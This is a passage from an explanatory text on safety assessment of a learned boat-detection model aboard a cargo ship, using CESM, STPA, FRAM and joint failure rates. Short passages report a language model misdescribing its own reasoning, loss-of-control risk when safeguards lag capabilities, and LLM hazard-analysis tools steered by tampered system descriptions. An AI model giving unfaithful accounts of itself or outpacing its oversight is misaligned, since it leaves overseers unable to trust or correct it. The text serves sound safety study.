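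A learned component that is usually right makes this kind of drift more likely. Flehmig and colleagues suggest that a highly reliable AI system and inattentive, untrained operators can together produce a culture of complacency, though they offer this as an illustration, without measurements. On the ship, suppose the logs record that officers confirmed 294 of the last 300 proposed turns, half of them within four seconds (again, invented numbers). Four seconds is hardly enough to look up and find a boat in mist. Under the manual, the officer decides, but on about half of those turns the navigation system may effectively have made the decision. The analyst should draw both versions of the structure, mark where they differ, and treat the officers' reliance on the model as something to measure.

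Officers know things about the structure that aren't in any document. *A framework to model the STPA hierarchical control structure*, which concerns autonomous ships, drew on seafarers' experience of tasks aboard conventional ships and found their information essential even to an initial description of what autonomous ships must do. The cargo company's analyst could start by asking officers what they do when the alarm sounds for the third time in an hour.

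Dobbe lists four conditions that help to check each controller: it needs a goal, including the safety limits it must enforce; the ability to affect the process; the ability to observe it; and a model of how it behaves. A human controller should also have a model of how the AI behaves. The watch officer has the goal and the means to steer, but may be unable to observe the process adequately in mist. The officer may also lack an adequate model of the AI, because an officer who has seen the vision model find 200 ferries may have no idea how well it detects a rowing boat.

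### Environment: systems around the system

The environment contains fog, rocks, tides and other vessels with crews. A ferry, for example, has a hull, a radar and an officer (composition). The officer steers the ferry and can call the cargo ship by radio (structure). The officer also watches the radar and predicts what the cargo ship will do (mechanism). The drifting boat needs a much shorter description: a hull and two people who cannot control where the wind takes them.

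With a learned component, the analyst has to describe a second environment, the one in which the training images were taken, because the component's weights are fitted to it. This environment is easy to leave out because Bunge's quadruple describes a system at a given instant, and the training environment existed earlier. Suppose the supplier discloses that it used 200,000 images, mostly from ferry routes in summer, and that 3% showed visibility under two nautical miles. The cargo ship sails in winter, with low sun, salt on the lenses, and cameras mounted ten metres higher. Each difference is a reason to doubt that the supplier's results apply to this ship.

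More images of fog might not close the gap. If people labelled the images by eye, they could mark only the boats they could see. The faintest boats would then go into the training set as open water, and the network would learn to report nothing in the cases where the officer most needs help. The company should ask the supplier how it labelled the images as well as how many it had. Labels based on radar or recorded positions would be better evidence, provided the small boats showed up on the radar or carried a transmitter.

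### Mechanisms: the function model

Analysts can find the operations that belong in the function model by using the Functional Analysis System Technique (FAST), which Charles Bytheway introduced in the 1960s to help engineers find alternative designs. They start with a function and ask how the system performs it to find more detailed functions, or why the system performs it to find more general ones.

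*Fast Augmented STPA* (Haugen and Rokseth, 2019) gives the example of a ship that uses its thrusters to stay in one place. The control software's main function is to minimise the difference between the ship's actual and desired position and heading. It does this by setting the force and direction of the thrusters. To set them, it must first calculate the difference and divide the force among the thrusters. A fault in any of these functions could send the ship off position. The analyst can place small trees of functions like this one inside the boxes of the control structure.

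The same questions give the cargo ship this tree:

- Keep clear of other vessels
  - Turn the ship in time
    - Detect the object (vision model)
    - Estimate its bearing and range (vision model)
    - Plan a turn (navigation system)
    - Confirm or reject the turn (officer, within 60 seconds)
    - Move the rudder and bring the ship clear (navigation system, within 90 seconds)

The names and times in brackets are additions. Haugen and Rokseth acknowledge that FAST does not show who performs a function and shows only weakly when it is performed, so they combine it with STPA. Without the times, the tree would contain every function needed to avoid the drifting boat but would not show that the turn at 15 knots comes too late. Haugen also mentions the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), in which the analyst records each function's timing, resources and preconditions. *Modelling Contemporary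 Complex Systems* (2026), published on a website devoted to FRAM, recommends it for systems too changeable to model with fixed structures and boundaries, because it focuses on how functions vary and depend on one another. An officer who takes five seconds to confirm on one night and 70 on another is a simple example of such variation.

Haugen and Rokseth say the small trees help teams think of more scenarios, but they demonstrate the method on one example and don't compare teams with and without it. A better-supported advantage is that an outsider can build a tree without access to the design. Any thruster controller must calculate a deviation somehow, so an outside analyst can list that function and ask what would happen if it failed. This suits the shipping company, which can't see inside the vision model.

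The same advantage hides a gap in the explanation of how the vision model works. The thruster produces the commanded force by using hydraulic pumps to change the angle of the propeller blades. The equivalent explanation for the vision model is that it detects a boat by computing features from pixels and combining them into a score. That description fits nearly every image detector, good or bad, and doesn't identify which features this one uses.

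### What a part is for and how it works

The argument that follows is an independent analysis of Haugen and DNV's scheme, and neither of them makes it. Haugen keeps Bunge's definition of a mechanism as a process that makes the system behave as it does, but his function model covers the operations that agents *must* perform to reach a goal. A part's function is its purpose, whereas its mechanism is what causes its behaviour, whether or not that behaviour serves a purpose. DNV comes closer to Bunge when it describes the function model as showing how inputs transform into outputs, but for a trained network people usually know this only for the inputs they have tried.

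In ordinary engineering, the difference between a function and the process that performs it rarely causes trouble. A designer starts with a function, such as changing the thrust, and chooses a process to perform it. The drawings connect the two, so someone who knows the function can usually work out the process from them. The thruster may still fail, but an engineer can trace the failure to a worn pump or a wrong entry in the table that converts force to blade angle.

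Training doesn't guarantee this connection. The supplier chooses an architecture, a set of images and a way of scoring errors, and a program then adjusts the weights until the score is good. Nobody chooses how the finished network finds boats, and any method that gives the right answers on the training images would score well.

Suppose the same training could have produced either of two networks, one that responds to the shape of a hull and one that responds mostly to the white water of a wake. Both may give the right answer in almost all the conditions in the training images, where nearly every boat was under way. They differ in the conditions the company's claim covers, because those include drifting boats, which leave no wake. The function model describes both networks as "detect the object", so refining that model cannot show which one is aboard.

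Testing may not show it either. The company requires the model to report a boat by half a nautical mile in at least 99 of 100 approaches. Suppose it tests 1,000 approaches, 20 of them to drifting boats, and the network that relies on wakes misses eight of the 20 and none of the others. The network has reported 992 of the 1,000 boats in time, so it passes. But the accident rate depends mostly on boats that lie dead ahead and don't move away, which the ship meets once every 4,000 hours. If those are all drifting boats, and the officer doesn't spot the ones the network misses, the ship hits 40% of them. It then has ten collisions in 100,000 hours, when the limit is one.

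Real networks and earlier learning methods have behaved much like this. In *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Wojciech Samek and Klaus-Robert Müller describe a method that won an image-recognition competition but identified boats by water and horses by a copyright mark on the photographs. Its score did not reveal this, because the test photographs had the same water and marks.

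Assurance doesn't require a complete account of every mechanism. Nobody designed the watch officer's brain, and ships have sailed with officers for centuries. But people have long experience of how officers fail, such as missing things when they are tired or talking on the radio. One officer's weaknesses are a fair guide to another's, and they don't all change at once. The vision model may miss a boat that any officer would easily spot, and its weaknesses may change with the next version. The company needs to know enough about the model's mechanism to predict how it will behave in the conditions of the claim, because it can't get that knowledge from experience when the detector is a new kind.

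The function model is still worth building, because it shows where a failure would matter and who would have to catch it. It becomes misleading only when somebody enters "detects boats" under mechanisms and adds nothing more. A more accurate entry would give the function, the process that people believe performs it, and the evidence for that belief. The evidence for the rudder is a drawing and an inspection, while the entry for the vision model in version 4 may rest on a guess.

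### Interpretability as evidence about mechanism

Interpretability research tries to recover the process from the trained network. Some of the most detailed results come from language models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method of carrying the one that children learn at school. "Adds two numbers" was a correct description of the function, but an engineer who assumed the school method or relied on the model's explanation would have had the wrong mechanism.

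The researchers checked accounts of this kind by suppressing or strengthening features inside the network and seeing whether the output changed as they expected. These tests give evidence about causes, which a list of functions can't provide. But the researchers estimate that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it relies on a substitute network that only approximates the original.

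In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a more discouraging result with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for separating a network's activity into recognisable features. The team tested whether they could spot harmful intent in users' requests. On kinds of request that weren't in the training data, they did worse than a much simpler probe of the same network, and the team decided to give work on sparse autoencoders lower priority. The shipping company has a similar problem, because it needs to know about fog that the supplier's images don't contain.

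Neither result concerns a boat detector, and a smaller vision network may be easier or harder to analyse. The company can test its own detector without access to the weights. Suppose it takes 200 pictures of moving boats in mist, edits out the wakes, and runs the original and edited pictures through the model. If detections fall from 198 to 120, the detector probably relies on the wakes. The editing itself might have caused the drop, so the company should also alter a similar patch of water elsewhere in each original picture and check that detections stay high. The supplier, which has the weights, could also look for features inside the network that respond to wakes.

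Such tests are better at exposing a bad process than at showing that a process is good. If detections drop sharply without the wake, the company knows which boats to test next and can ask for a retrained model. If they don't, it has ruled out one shortcut but not the many others that nobody has thought of. For now, interpretability can provide some of the evidence in the mechanism entry and help the company decide where to test, but it can't provide the equivalent of the rudder's drawing.

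### Choosing a level of abstraction

Haugen would have the company leave out whatever doesn't serve the knowledge it seeks, even though it could record every pixel operation and every officer's sleeping pattern. DNV separates two senses of "level". An ontological level concerns what the model represents, such as whole ships or single pumps, while an epistemic level concerns the kind of knowledge someone wants. The two often go together, but one model can serve several needs. For example, engineers can use a ship simulator to test software, and instructors can use it to train officers.

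An analyst should therefore begin with a question. Three questions about the cargo ship call for different models:

- Can the ship clear a boat that it detects at half a nautical mile? This needs the agents, their times and the ship's speed. The vision model can be a single box with a detection range.
- Why does the vision model miss drifting boats? The box has to be opened to show the cameras, the sharpening, the threshold and whatever is known of the features. The timetable can stay out.
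- Why do officers confirm turns without looking? This needs the officers, the false alarms, their hours and the company's timetable. The features hardly matter.

DNV's position paper makes a similar division between the AI component, the AI-enabled system, the operational context and governance. This list is a useful prompt, but an analyst who models all four to the same depth will spend much of the effort on things that don't affect the claim. Haugen suggests using the "how" and "why" questions of FAST to move between levels, so that each box in a coarse model stands for functions shown in a finer one.

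Two tests help show whether a model's level of detail suits the question. If two situations have different outcomes at sea but look the same in the model, the model is too coarse. A model with a single detection rate for all boats fails this test because it gives a drifting boat and a moving one the same chance of being seen. If the analyst can remove an item without changing any answer, the model is more detailed than it needs to be.

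Representing a component coarsely is riskier when the component is learned. An analyst can often replace a pump with one failure rate, because the rate stays roughly the same from one voyage to the next within the pump's rated conditions. But a vision model's miss rate is an average over the boats and weather in a particular test, so it changes if the same model is used on a coast with more rowing boats. The analyst should record the conditions beside the number, and examine the component in more detail again when they no longer hold.

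### Where to stop modelling the environment

Haugen points out that the target system is part of the environment of its environment. The ferry is in the cargo ship's environment, so the ferry needs its own CESM model. That model's environment contains the cargo ship, whose environment again contains the ferry. Taken literally, the instruction to model the environment with all four elements requires an endless series of models.

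Haugen doesn't say where to stop in this case, but he discusses a similar regress in arguments, where every justification seems to need another. He would end that regress at a statement that needs no further support, though he accepts that people sometimes have to stop sooner because continuing would take too many resources. Haugen and Rokseth set a narrower limit for hazard analysis by considering only hazards that the system under investigation may cause. A fire in the ferry's galley can stay out of the model unless it affects how the ferry moves near the cargo ship.

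These limits reduce the work but don't remove the loop, because the two ships affect each other. A workable approach, which goes beyond Haugen's, is to represent the other system by the widest range of behaviour it could reasonably show. If the claim holds across that range, no further model is necessary. For example, a drifting boat might move at up to one knot in any direction. The analyst can check the turn against the worst of these movements without modelling what the people aboard are thinking.

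Suppose the ferry approaches head-on at 10 knots, so the two ships close at 20. If the vision model detected the ferry only at half a nautical mile, they would have 90 seconds, and the cargo ship may need 150. But a ferry is large, so suppose tests show that the model detects one at 1.5 nautical miles. That gives 270 seconds, 120 more than the cargo ship may need, provided the ferry holds its course. If the ferry might turn in any direction at any moment, the claim fails, because no ship can keep clear of another that is free to follow it.

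The analyst now has a reason to model the ferry's officer. That officer sees the cargo ship hold its course for up to a minute while the cargo ship's officer decides, and may conclude that it isn't going to turn. The ferry might then turn across the cargo ship's path just as the cargo ship starts to turn. The analyst will find this scenario only if the ferry's model includes the cargo ship.

An analyst looking for hazards does not need to model what the ferry's officer thinks the cargo ship's officer expects the ferry to do. The ferry can only hold its course, change speed or turn. Once the analyst has listed every such manoeuvre that a competent or mistaken officer might make, another layer of expectations changes only how likely each one is. Those likelihoods matter when estimating an accident rate, but recordings of how ferries behave near the ship are a better source for them than more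 guesses about what the officers expect.

Another option is to change the level of abstraction and treat the encounter as the system. Both ships become parts of it, and each officer's beliefs about the other ship appear once, in the model of that officer. The fog and the coast remain as the environment. The loop is still there, but as an ordinary interaction inside the model, which the analyst can follow second by second. The drawback is that the company is modelling a ferry it doesn't control, so its description of the ferry is an assumption that someone has to monitor. If ferry crews learn that this ship always turns late and start turning first, the assumption no longer holds.

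### The ship's CESM model

The table combines the four models in the detail needed for the claim about the ship in mist, using the same invented details as before. The last column is part of the model because an unmarked blank looks like something the analyst has checked.

| Element and model | Entries for the ship | What the learned component changes | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition: object model | Four cameras, vision model, navigation system, screen, rudder, engines, officers, master, company staff and procedures | The vision model becomes a set of versioned parts: sharpening, weights and threshold, with a record of the training images. A language model would add prompts. | What the training images contain |
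| Structure: agent model | The company directs the officers; the officer confirms turns or steers by hand; the navigation system directs the rudder and engines; the vision model supplies reports | The vision model decides in practice when anyone is asked to act, and quick confirmations can hand the decision to the navigation system | How often officers look out before they confirm |
| Environment: nested system models | Mist, coast, drifting boats, ferries and their crews, the supplier, the flag state and the coastal authority | The analyst must also describe the environment of the training images and compare it with the ship's | How the supplier labelled faint boats; how ferry crews respond to a late turn |
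| Mechanisms: function model, with the process and evidence for each function | Detect, estimate range, plan, confirm within 60 seconds, bring the ship clear within 90 | Training produced the detection process and nobody specified it, so the function doesn't reveal how the model will behave in mist | Whether detection depends on wakes or some other shortcut |

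## Finding unsafe interactions before they happen

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst examines each command in the ship's control structure, asks when it would be dangerous, and then asks how that danger could arise while everyone is doing their job.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the work into four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and build loss scenarios. The company already has its control structure diagram, so the other three steps remain.

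### Losses and hazards

A loss is a harm that stakeholders refuse to accept. The ship's list is short:

- L-1: Someone on any vessel dies or is injured.
- L-2: The ship damages itself, another vessel or the coast.
- L-3: The cargo arrives late.

A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, repeat three tests from the handbook. A hazard must be a condition of the system, as opposed to a faulty part or a feature of the surroundings. It must lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. And it must be a condition that the system never needs to be in. "Fog" fails the first test, and so does "a broken camera". "The ship is moving" fails the last one, because a ship has to move to deliver its cargo. Two hazards that pass are:

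- H-1: The ship is closer to another vessel than its minimum safe distance.
- H-2: The ship is in water too shallow for it.

Inverting a hazard gives a constraint, such as "the ship must keep its minimum safe distance from other vessels". The ship also needs a second kind of constraint, like the one Senczyszyn and colleagues add for a delivery drone. If the drone gets too close to something, the system must detect this and act to prevent a collision.

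### Unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is one that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) lists five parts of a full description: the controller, the control action, how it is unsafe, the context and the hazard. The table gives one example of each kind of unsafe control action for the watch officer.

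| How the action is unsafe | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The officer orders no turn when a drifting boat lies dead ahead at half a nautical mile | H-1 |
| Given wrongly | The officer confirms a turn when the new course leads towards a second boat | H-1 |
| Mistimed or out of order | The officer confirms a turn when the ship will reach the boat in less than 90 seconds | H-1 |
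| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The officer stops steering by hand when the boat still lies close to the planned course | H-1 |

The last row applies only to actions that continue over time, such as steering by hand, which can stop too soon or go on until the ship reaches shallow water. It does not apply to confirming a turn, which takes one button press. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, which applies STPA to software built around machine learning, splits the same list into six checks, so that an analyst considers timing separately from order, and stopping too early separately from going on too long.

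At this stage the analyst ignores safeguards. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, notes that this step does not establish what the causes are or whether mitigations exist. The row stays in the table even if somebody objects that the officer would surely see the second boat.

### Loss scenarios in which nobody breaks a rule

A loss scenario explains how an unsafe control action could occur, or why a correct command could have no effect. Often the cause is that the controller's process model is wrong. In an example from Thomas (2024), a spacecraft's legs vibrate as they unfold during landing, which produces a signal that normally indicates touchdown. The computer's process model then has the craft on the ground, so the computer shuts off the thrusters in mid-air and the craft crashes.

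*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes scenarios in which a loss can occur even though every component in the control loop works properly. The four scenarios below are invented examples.

In this scenario, the ship does not turn to avoid a boat. The vision model gives a grey hull in mist a confidence score of 0.58, which is below the alarm threshold of 0.60, so no alarm sounds. The company chose that threshold to keep false alarms to three a watch, as the officers had agreed. The model is allowed to miss one boat in 100, so it still meets its requirement. The officer keeps a proper look-out, but the hull is at the limit of what anyone can see.

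**A turn towards a second boat.** The officer confirms a turn around one boat while mist hides another. Thirty seconds into the turn, the model reports the second boat half a nautical mile ahead on the new course. The navigation system always finishes one turn before it proposes the next, and this turn has 60 seconds left. The officer then has 60 seconds to confirm the next turn, and the ship needs up to 90 seconds to come clear. Avoiding the second boat can therefore take up to 210 seconds, but at 10 knots the ship reaches it in 180.

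**A late turn.** The model reports a boat half a nautical mile away, loses it in thicker mist after 40 seconds, and reports it five seconds later as a new object. The navigation system replaces its first proposal with a second, which gives the officer another 60 seconds to confirm. The officer waits to see whether the report is steady and confirms after 55 seconds. The turn begins 100 seconds after the first report and takes 90 seconds, so the ship gets clear of the boat 10 seconds too late.

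The officer steers around a boat by hand. The boat enters a gap between two cameras and disappears from the screen. The manual lets officers return to automatic steering once the screen is clear, so the officer does, ending the turn too soon. The navigation system then resumes the planned course, which leads back towards the boat.

Something like the late turn happened on a road in Arizona in 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. American investigators found that the software kept changing how it classified her. Each time, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path.

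The scenarios lead to requirements. The 60-second limit should run from the first report, even if the object vanishes for a moment. The navigation system should be able to change its plan during a turn. Officers should hand back the steering only when the ship has passed the boat's last known position by a set distance. For the first scenario, the screen could show a faint mark, without an alarm, for low-scoring objects dead ahead. But the marks would clutter the screen, and an officer might learn to ignore them, so the analyst has to repeat the steps for the new design.

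None of these changes makes the vision model more accurate. An analyst who had recorded only "model misses boat" would probably have asked the supplier for a better model and left the other three problems unfixed.

It is hard to know whether the list of scenarios is complete. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for writing them, partly so that reviewers can spot gaps and partly because newcomers get stuck at this step.

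### FRAM and ordinary variation

Analysts use STPA to look for commands that break a safety constraint. They use safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to study how everyday work varies. FRAM is based on the idea that people get things done by adjusting to circumstances, and that these adjustments occasionally combine to cause an accident.

The analyst first lists the functions the work requires, such as "report objects" or "confirm turn". Each function has up to six aspects: input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. One function's output may be another's input, precondition or resource, and these links form a network. The analyst then describes how each output normally varies, follows the variations through the network to see where they reinforce one another, and looks for ways to monitor or dampen them.

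Suppose an officer on the ship usually takes 15 seconds to confirm a turn. In drizzle the model's reports flicker, and officers wait about 40 seconds longer for them to settle. At midnight one officer hands over to another, and their conversation also adds about 40 seconds. With either delay alone, confirmation takes 55 seconds, which is within the 60-second limit. When it drizzles at midnight, both delays apply and confirmation takes 95 seconds. The turn itself takes another 90, for a total of 185 seconds, but the ship has only 180. Nobody would list the handover as a hazard, because officers do it every night.

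STPA is the better choice when the analyst can say who controls what and needs requirements that trace back to a hazard. FRAM is more useful when the written procedure doesn't describe well how people actually work, or when several people share a task and no one is clearly in command. FRAM requires interviews and observation, and it doesn't provide a list of hazards or a rule for when to stop the analysis. The company could apply STPA to the whole ship and use FRAM for the bridge at night.

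### A process model that nobody can read

In STPA, the analyst asks what picture of the situation a controller had and which feedback produced it. Engineers can find out what that picture was by printing the navigation system's list of objects or by asking an officer, but the vision model gives them only its reports. Since the vision model acts as a sensor on this ship, the analyst can at least see where a wrong report enters the navigation system's list.

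If the supplier sold a single network that took in images and moved the rudder, even that point would disappear. Senczyszyn and colleagues studied such a case in a simulated drone that learned to fly by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results. They argue that ordinary STPA assumes an analyst can isolate control actions and their contexts, whereas the drone's control logic is spread across its network. They therefore divided the mission into phases, such as avoiding obstacles and landing, and treated "obstacle avoidance" as one control action. The four kinds of unsafe action still applied: the drone might fail to avoid a tree, swerve when there was no tree, react too late, or not swerve far enough.

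To find loss scenarios, the researchers flew the drone instead of reasoning from a diagram. They ran 20 flights past a tree at each of several wind speeds. The drone succeeded in every flight without wind, in 95% of flights at 4.5 metres a second, in 55% at 9 and in 40% at 18. In still air, it succeeded in 90% of flights past a cluster of three trees. Most failures happened because the drone swerved by the wrong amount.

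The most useful result is that the drone came closer to the tree than its minimum distance of 0.25 metres even in the flights past a single tree without wind, all of which were successful. The success rate counts only losses, so it did not reveal this hazard, which the team knew to look for from the STPA constraint. The team still concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with wind up to 4.5 metres a second. That conclusion is hard to accept when the drone had broken the constraint in still air. Twenty flights is also a small sample, since a drone that failed in 14% of flights would still have about a 5% chance of completing 20 in a row. The team changed the training to address both problems but has not yet published the results.

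They also acknowledge that such tests reveal correlations between conditions and failures but little about causes. The last step of STPA is to identify causes, but with a learned controller the analyst often has to settle for a correlation, such as "it fails in strong wind".

### Errors that depend on the input

A pump has few failure modes. It can stop, leak or run too slowly, and an engineer can consider each in turn. A vision model missing a boat is harder to consider as a single failure mode because it can happen in many different situations, and the model may handle two of them differently even though they look the same to a person.

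A scenario with that wording is therefore too vague to act on. "The model misses boats without wakes in mist" is better, because a tester can check it. An analyst who has no evidence for it yet should label it as a hypothesis. Nobody can list every such condition, so the company also needs a scenario for a miss of unknown cause, with some protection that works whatever the cause, such as the lower speed.

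FRAM has a similar difficulty. Officers can explain why they take longer to confirm in drizzle, and an analyst can watch them do it, but nobody aboard can explain why the model's detection range drops from one image to the next. An analyst can measure how much the range varies, but only for the boats and weather in the tests.

### When the list of actions has no end

The officer has a few control actions, whereas a general-purpose model can produce any text or image and, if it has access to other software, can combine that software's functions in ways nobody planned.

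Rismani and colleagues met this problem in one of their three case studies, a text-to-image platform that artists use to make storyboards for videos. (The others were a warning system for sepsis in premature babies and a program that sets insulin doses.) The platform had open-ended uses, so a boundary around "use of the platform" was too vague to show whether anyone could control a given hazard. They instead drew the boundary around making and publishing one storyboard. Within that boundary, people choose the prompts, apply the safety filters and decide whether to publish.

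The shipping company could do something similar if it added a language model to summarise nearby traffic. It could list the channels through which the model affects the ship, even though it can't list every sentence the model might write. Suppose the only channel is a text box on the officer's screen. Matching the four kinds of unsafe action, the summary might leave out a boat, put it on the wrong side, appear after the officer has already turned, or keep showing "no traffic" after a boat has come into view. The list of channels is complete as long as the model can't act outside its permissions, but a list of what an officer might do after reading the text would be incomplete.

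Several researchers have applied STPA to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Mylius used it on a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent working inside an AI company, and concluded that it can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the constraint that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. This constraint is sensible but hard to verify, because it requires knowing what the model can do, and tests can miss some of its abilities.

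Rismani and colleagues likewise found loss scenarios in which a model's abilities or uses changed faster than its safeguards. Ordinary software can also change faster than its safeguards, so their claim that these scenarios are unique to AI is too strong. The difference is that a programmer can usually say what an ordinary update was meant to change.

They also found that a component's place in the control structure can change. The sepsis warning system, then under development in the Netherlands, advises the clinician, who makes the decision. If a hospital required physicians to use the system, it would in effect direct them, and the analyst would have to redraw the diagram.

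Rismani and colleagues concluded that the steps of STPA carry over to AI, and that identifying unsafe control actions needs the least change. They based this on their experience of applying the method. The lead author did each analysis, and experts and co-authors checked it. This shows that the method is usable on AI systems, but not how many hazards it missed.

### Adding a safeguard that raises the risk

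Analysts usually want to rank the scenarios that STPA produces, and for that they need some estimate of risk. Flehmig and colleagues argue that the usual expression leaves out the interactions that STPA looks for. It describes risk as a set of triplets, one for each accident scenario:

R = {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}

Here sᵢ is a scenario, fᵢ its likelihood and cᵢ its consequences. They propose a further term for socio-technical alignment, the degree to which the AI system, its operators and the organisation work well together:

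R = STA × {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}

STA ranges from just above 0 to 2. A value below 1 reduces the risk, 1 leaves it unchanged and a value above 1 increases it. The value depends on technical alignment (such as whether the AI system's limits are clear to its users), human alignment (such as operators' competence and trust) and organisational alignment (such as safety culture and training).

Flehmig and colleagues compare a basic design of the hydrogen refuelling system with one that adds two safeguards: a monitor for the AI model and a check on its input data. Under the usual expression for risk, the safeguards tend to reduce risk because the model misses fewer leaks. Flehmig and colleagues object that the safeguards also make the operators' work more complicated. Operators may respond worse than before if nobody explains the monitor well, or if it contradicts the model during a leak.

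The warning applies to the cargo ship. Suppose the company adds a monitor that alerts the officer when camera images look unreliable. To use invented numbers, the monitor reduces the vision model's misses from 1 to 0.5 per 100 approaches, but the extra alerts raise the officer's late or wrong responses from 1 to 3 per 100. If the navigation system fails in 0.1 per 100 approaches and all three kinds of failure are independent, the ship now fails to come clear in about 3.6 of every 100 approaches, up from 2.1 and above the company's limit of 3.

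However, an analyst could do this calculation without a new variable by noticing that the monitor changes the officer's behaviour and adjusting the likelihood accordingly. Flehmig and colleagues accept that the usual expression can include such effects, but argue that analysts tend to overlook them when they have no term of their own. That is a reasonable argument for a checklist but a weaker one for a multiplier, because one value of STA applies to every scenario, although poor training may matter greatly in one and not at all in another. The upper limit of 2 would also mean that misalignment can at most double the risk, and they give no evidence for that.

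They didn't calculate STA for the hydrogen system, and they say the case isn't a formal validation. For now, a company can use the three headings to question a proposed safeguard, but shouldn't score the answers numerically.

### Signs of a poor analysis

In *STPA analysis for safe operation of maritime autonomous surface ship*, Park and Kim (2025) examined a ship under remote control from shore after one of its systems had gone outside its design limits. They used expert workshops to identify 10 hazards, 31 unsafe control actions and 92 loss scenarios. Some of the scenarios are useful to an assessor, such as one in which the ship loses contact with the shore and keeps following the last command it received.

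But four of the 10 hazards are failures of components, such as sensors, and another is unexpected weather. None of those five is a hazard by the handbook's tests. Starting from them shifts the analysis back towards component failures, which STPA was supposed to look beyond.

Many of the loss scenarios also describe the consequences of a failure instead of its causes. The four scenarios for a ship that doesn't switch to backup propulsion include drifting into heavy traffic and drifting towards shallow water. Neither explains why the backup stayed off, so a designer can't tell from them what to change. The same four scenarios are repeated word for word for a ship that doesn't switch to backup sensors. A large number of scenarios is therefore poor evidence of a thorough search.

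Another bad sign is an analysis that gives "human error" as the final cause, because the useful questions are usually about what led to the error. *Towards safe human–machine interaction in remotely controlled ships*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, gives the example of an operator who sends a command to avoid a collision too late. It combines STPA with a scheme for classifying human factors and traces the delay to problems at three levels, each of which somebody can fix. The operator has too much information on a cluttered screen. Supervisors provided too little simulator training and didn't monitor the workload. The organisation put throughput ahead of managing fatigue and designing the control room well.

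An analysis that drew on five experts found 27 unsafe control actions and 42 causal factors for a remotely controlled ship with a small crew. Several of the factors, such as an operator in a "suboptimal physical or mental condition" and "defective algorithms", are too general to act on. An assessor should treat "model error" like "human error", and ask which images the model got wrong, what the company knew about them, and why nothing else on the ship caught the mistake.

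Missing context is easier to spot. "The officer confirms a turn" can't be judged safe or unsafe until the analyst specifies where the other boats are. It also helps to count the scenarios in which every part works as specified. If there are none, the team has probably analysed only component failures, as in a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA).

Different analysts will produce different lists from the same diagram, and Rismani and colleagues suggest having several people do the analysis and comparing the results. Language models can help with the routine part. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that they were effective at working systematically through the checklist of unsafe control actions, with practitioners then reviewing the output.

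Hazard-analysis tools built on language models also need scrutiny. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to one such tool and identifies hazards including unlogged model calls, reports issued with unresolved validation errors, and tampered system descriptions that steer the analysis. If the shipping company uses such a tool, it should record which model version drafted each row of the table and have a watch officer read the rows before anyone relies on them.

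## Measuring how people and the model fail together

A loss scenario explains how the vision model and the watch officer can both miss a boat, but the company also needs to know how often that will happen. It can multiply the model's miss rate by the officer's only if the two fail independently. On a ship they rarely do, because the fog that hides a boat from the cameras also hides it from the officer.

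A joint failure is an event in which the model errs and the person doesn't correct it. A false alarm counts if the officer confirms an unnecessary turn, but this section mostly deals with missed boats.

### The joint failure rate

In any one situation, the calculation is simple. If the model misses 15% of boats in fog, and the officer misses 40% of the boats that the model missed, then 6% of boats in fog get past both. The company repeats this for every situation, weights each result by how common the situation is, and adds them up:

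J = Σ p(x) · m(x) · h(x)

Here p(x) is the share of encounters in situation *x*, m(x) is the model's miss rate in that situation, and h(x) is the officer's miss rate for boats the model missed.

The table shows this calculation for the ship, using a new set of invented numbers. "Fog" means visibility of 0.5 to 2 nautical miles.

| Situation | Share of encounters | Model misses | Officer misses too | Both miss, as a share of all encounters |
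|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 10% | 15% | 40% | 0.60% |
| Clear air | 90% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.0045% |
| All | 100% | 1.95% | 4.9% | 0.60% |

Multiplying the two averages, 1.95% and 4.9%, gives about 0.10%, but the real rate is six times as high. If the company would accept a rate of 0.2%, it would wrongly decide to sail based on this calculation. Fog accounts for 99% of the joint failures, though it is present in only a tenth of encounters.

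The gap between the two figures is the covariance, which measures how far the two miss rates rise and fall together from one situation to another:

J = (average of m) × (average of h) + cov(m, h)

For the ship, the covariance is about 0.51%, most of it from fog, where both miss rates are far above their averages. The equation is only algebra, so it always holds. It is useful when h doesn't depend on the model, meaning that officers spot boats equally well with or without it. The company can then measure the officers separately. Otherwise, it has to measure them while they use the model.

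A model with a higher average miss rate can therefore produce a lower joint miss rate. Suppose a rival product uses infrared cameras and misses 5% of boats in fog and 3% in clear air. Its average miss rate is 3.2%, well above the first model's 1.95%, but the joint rate falls to about 0.23% because the rival misses boats mostly when the officer can see them.

### How common the problem is

The calculation comes from work on breast cancer screening. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) applied methods for analysing redundant equipment to doctors who read mammograms with the help of a computer. They warned against assuming that the doctor and the computer fail independently.

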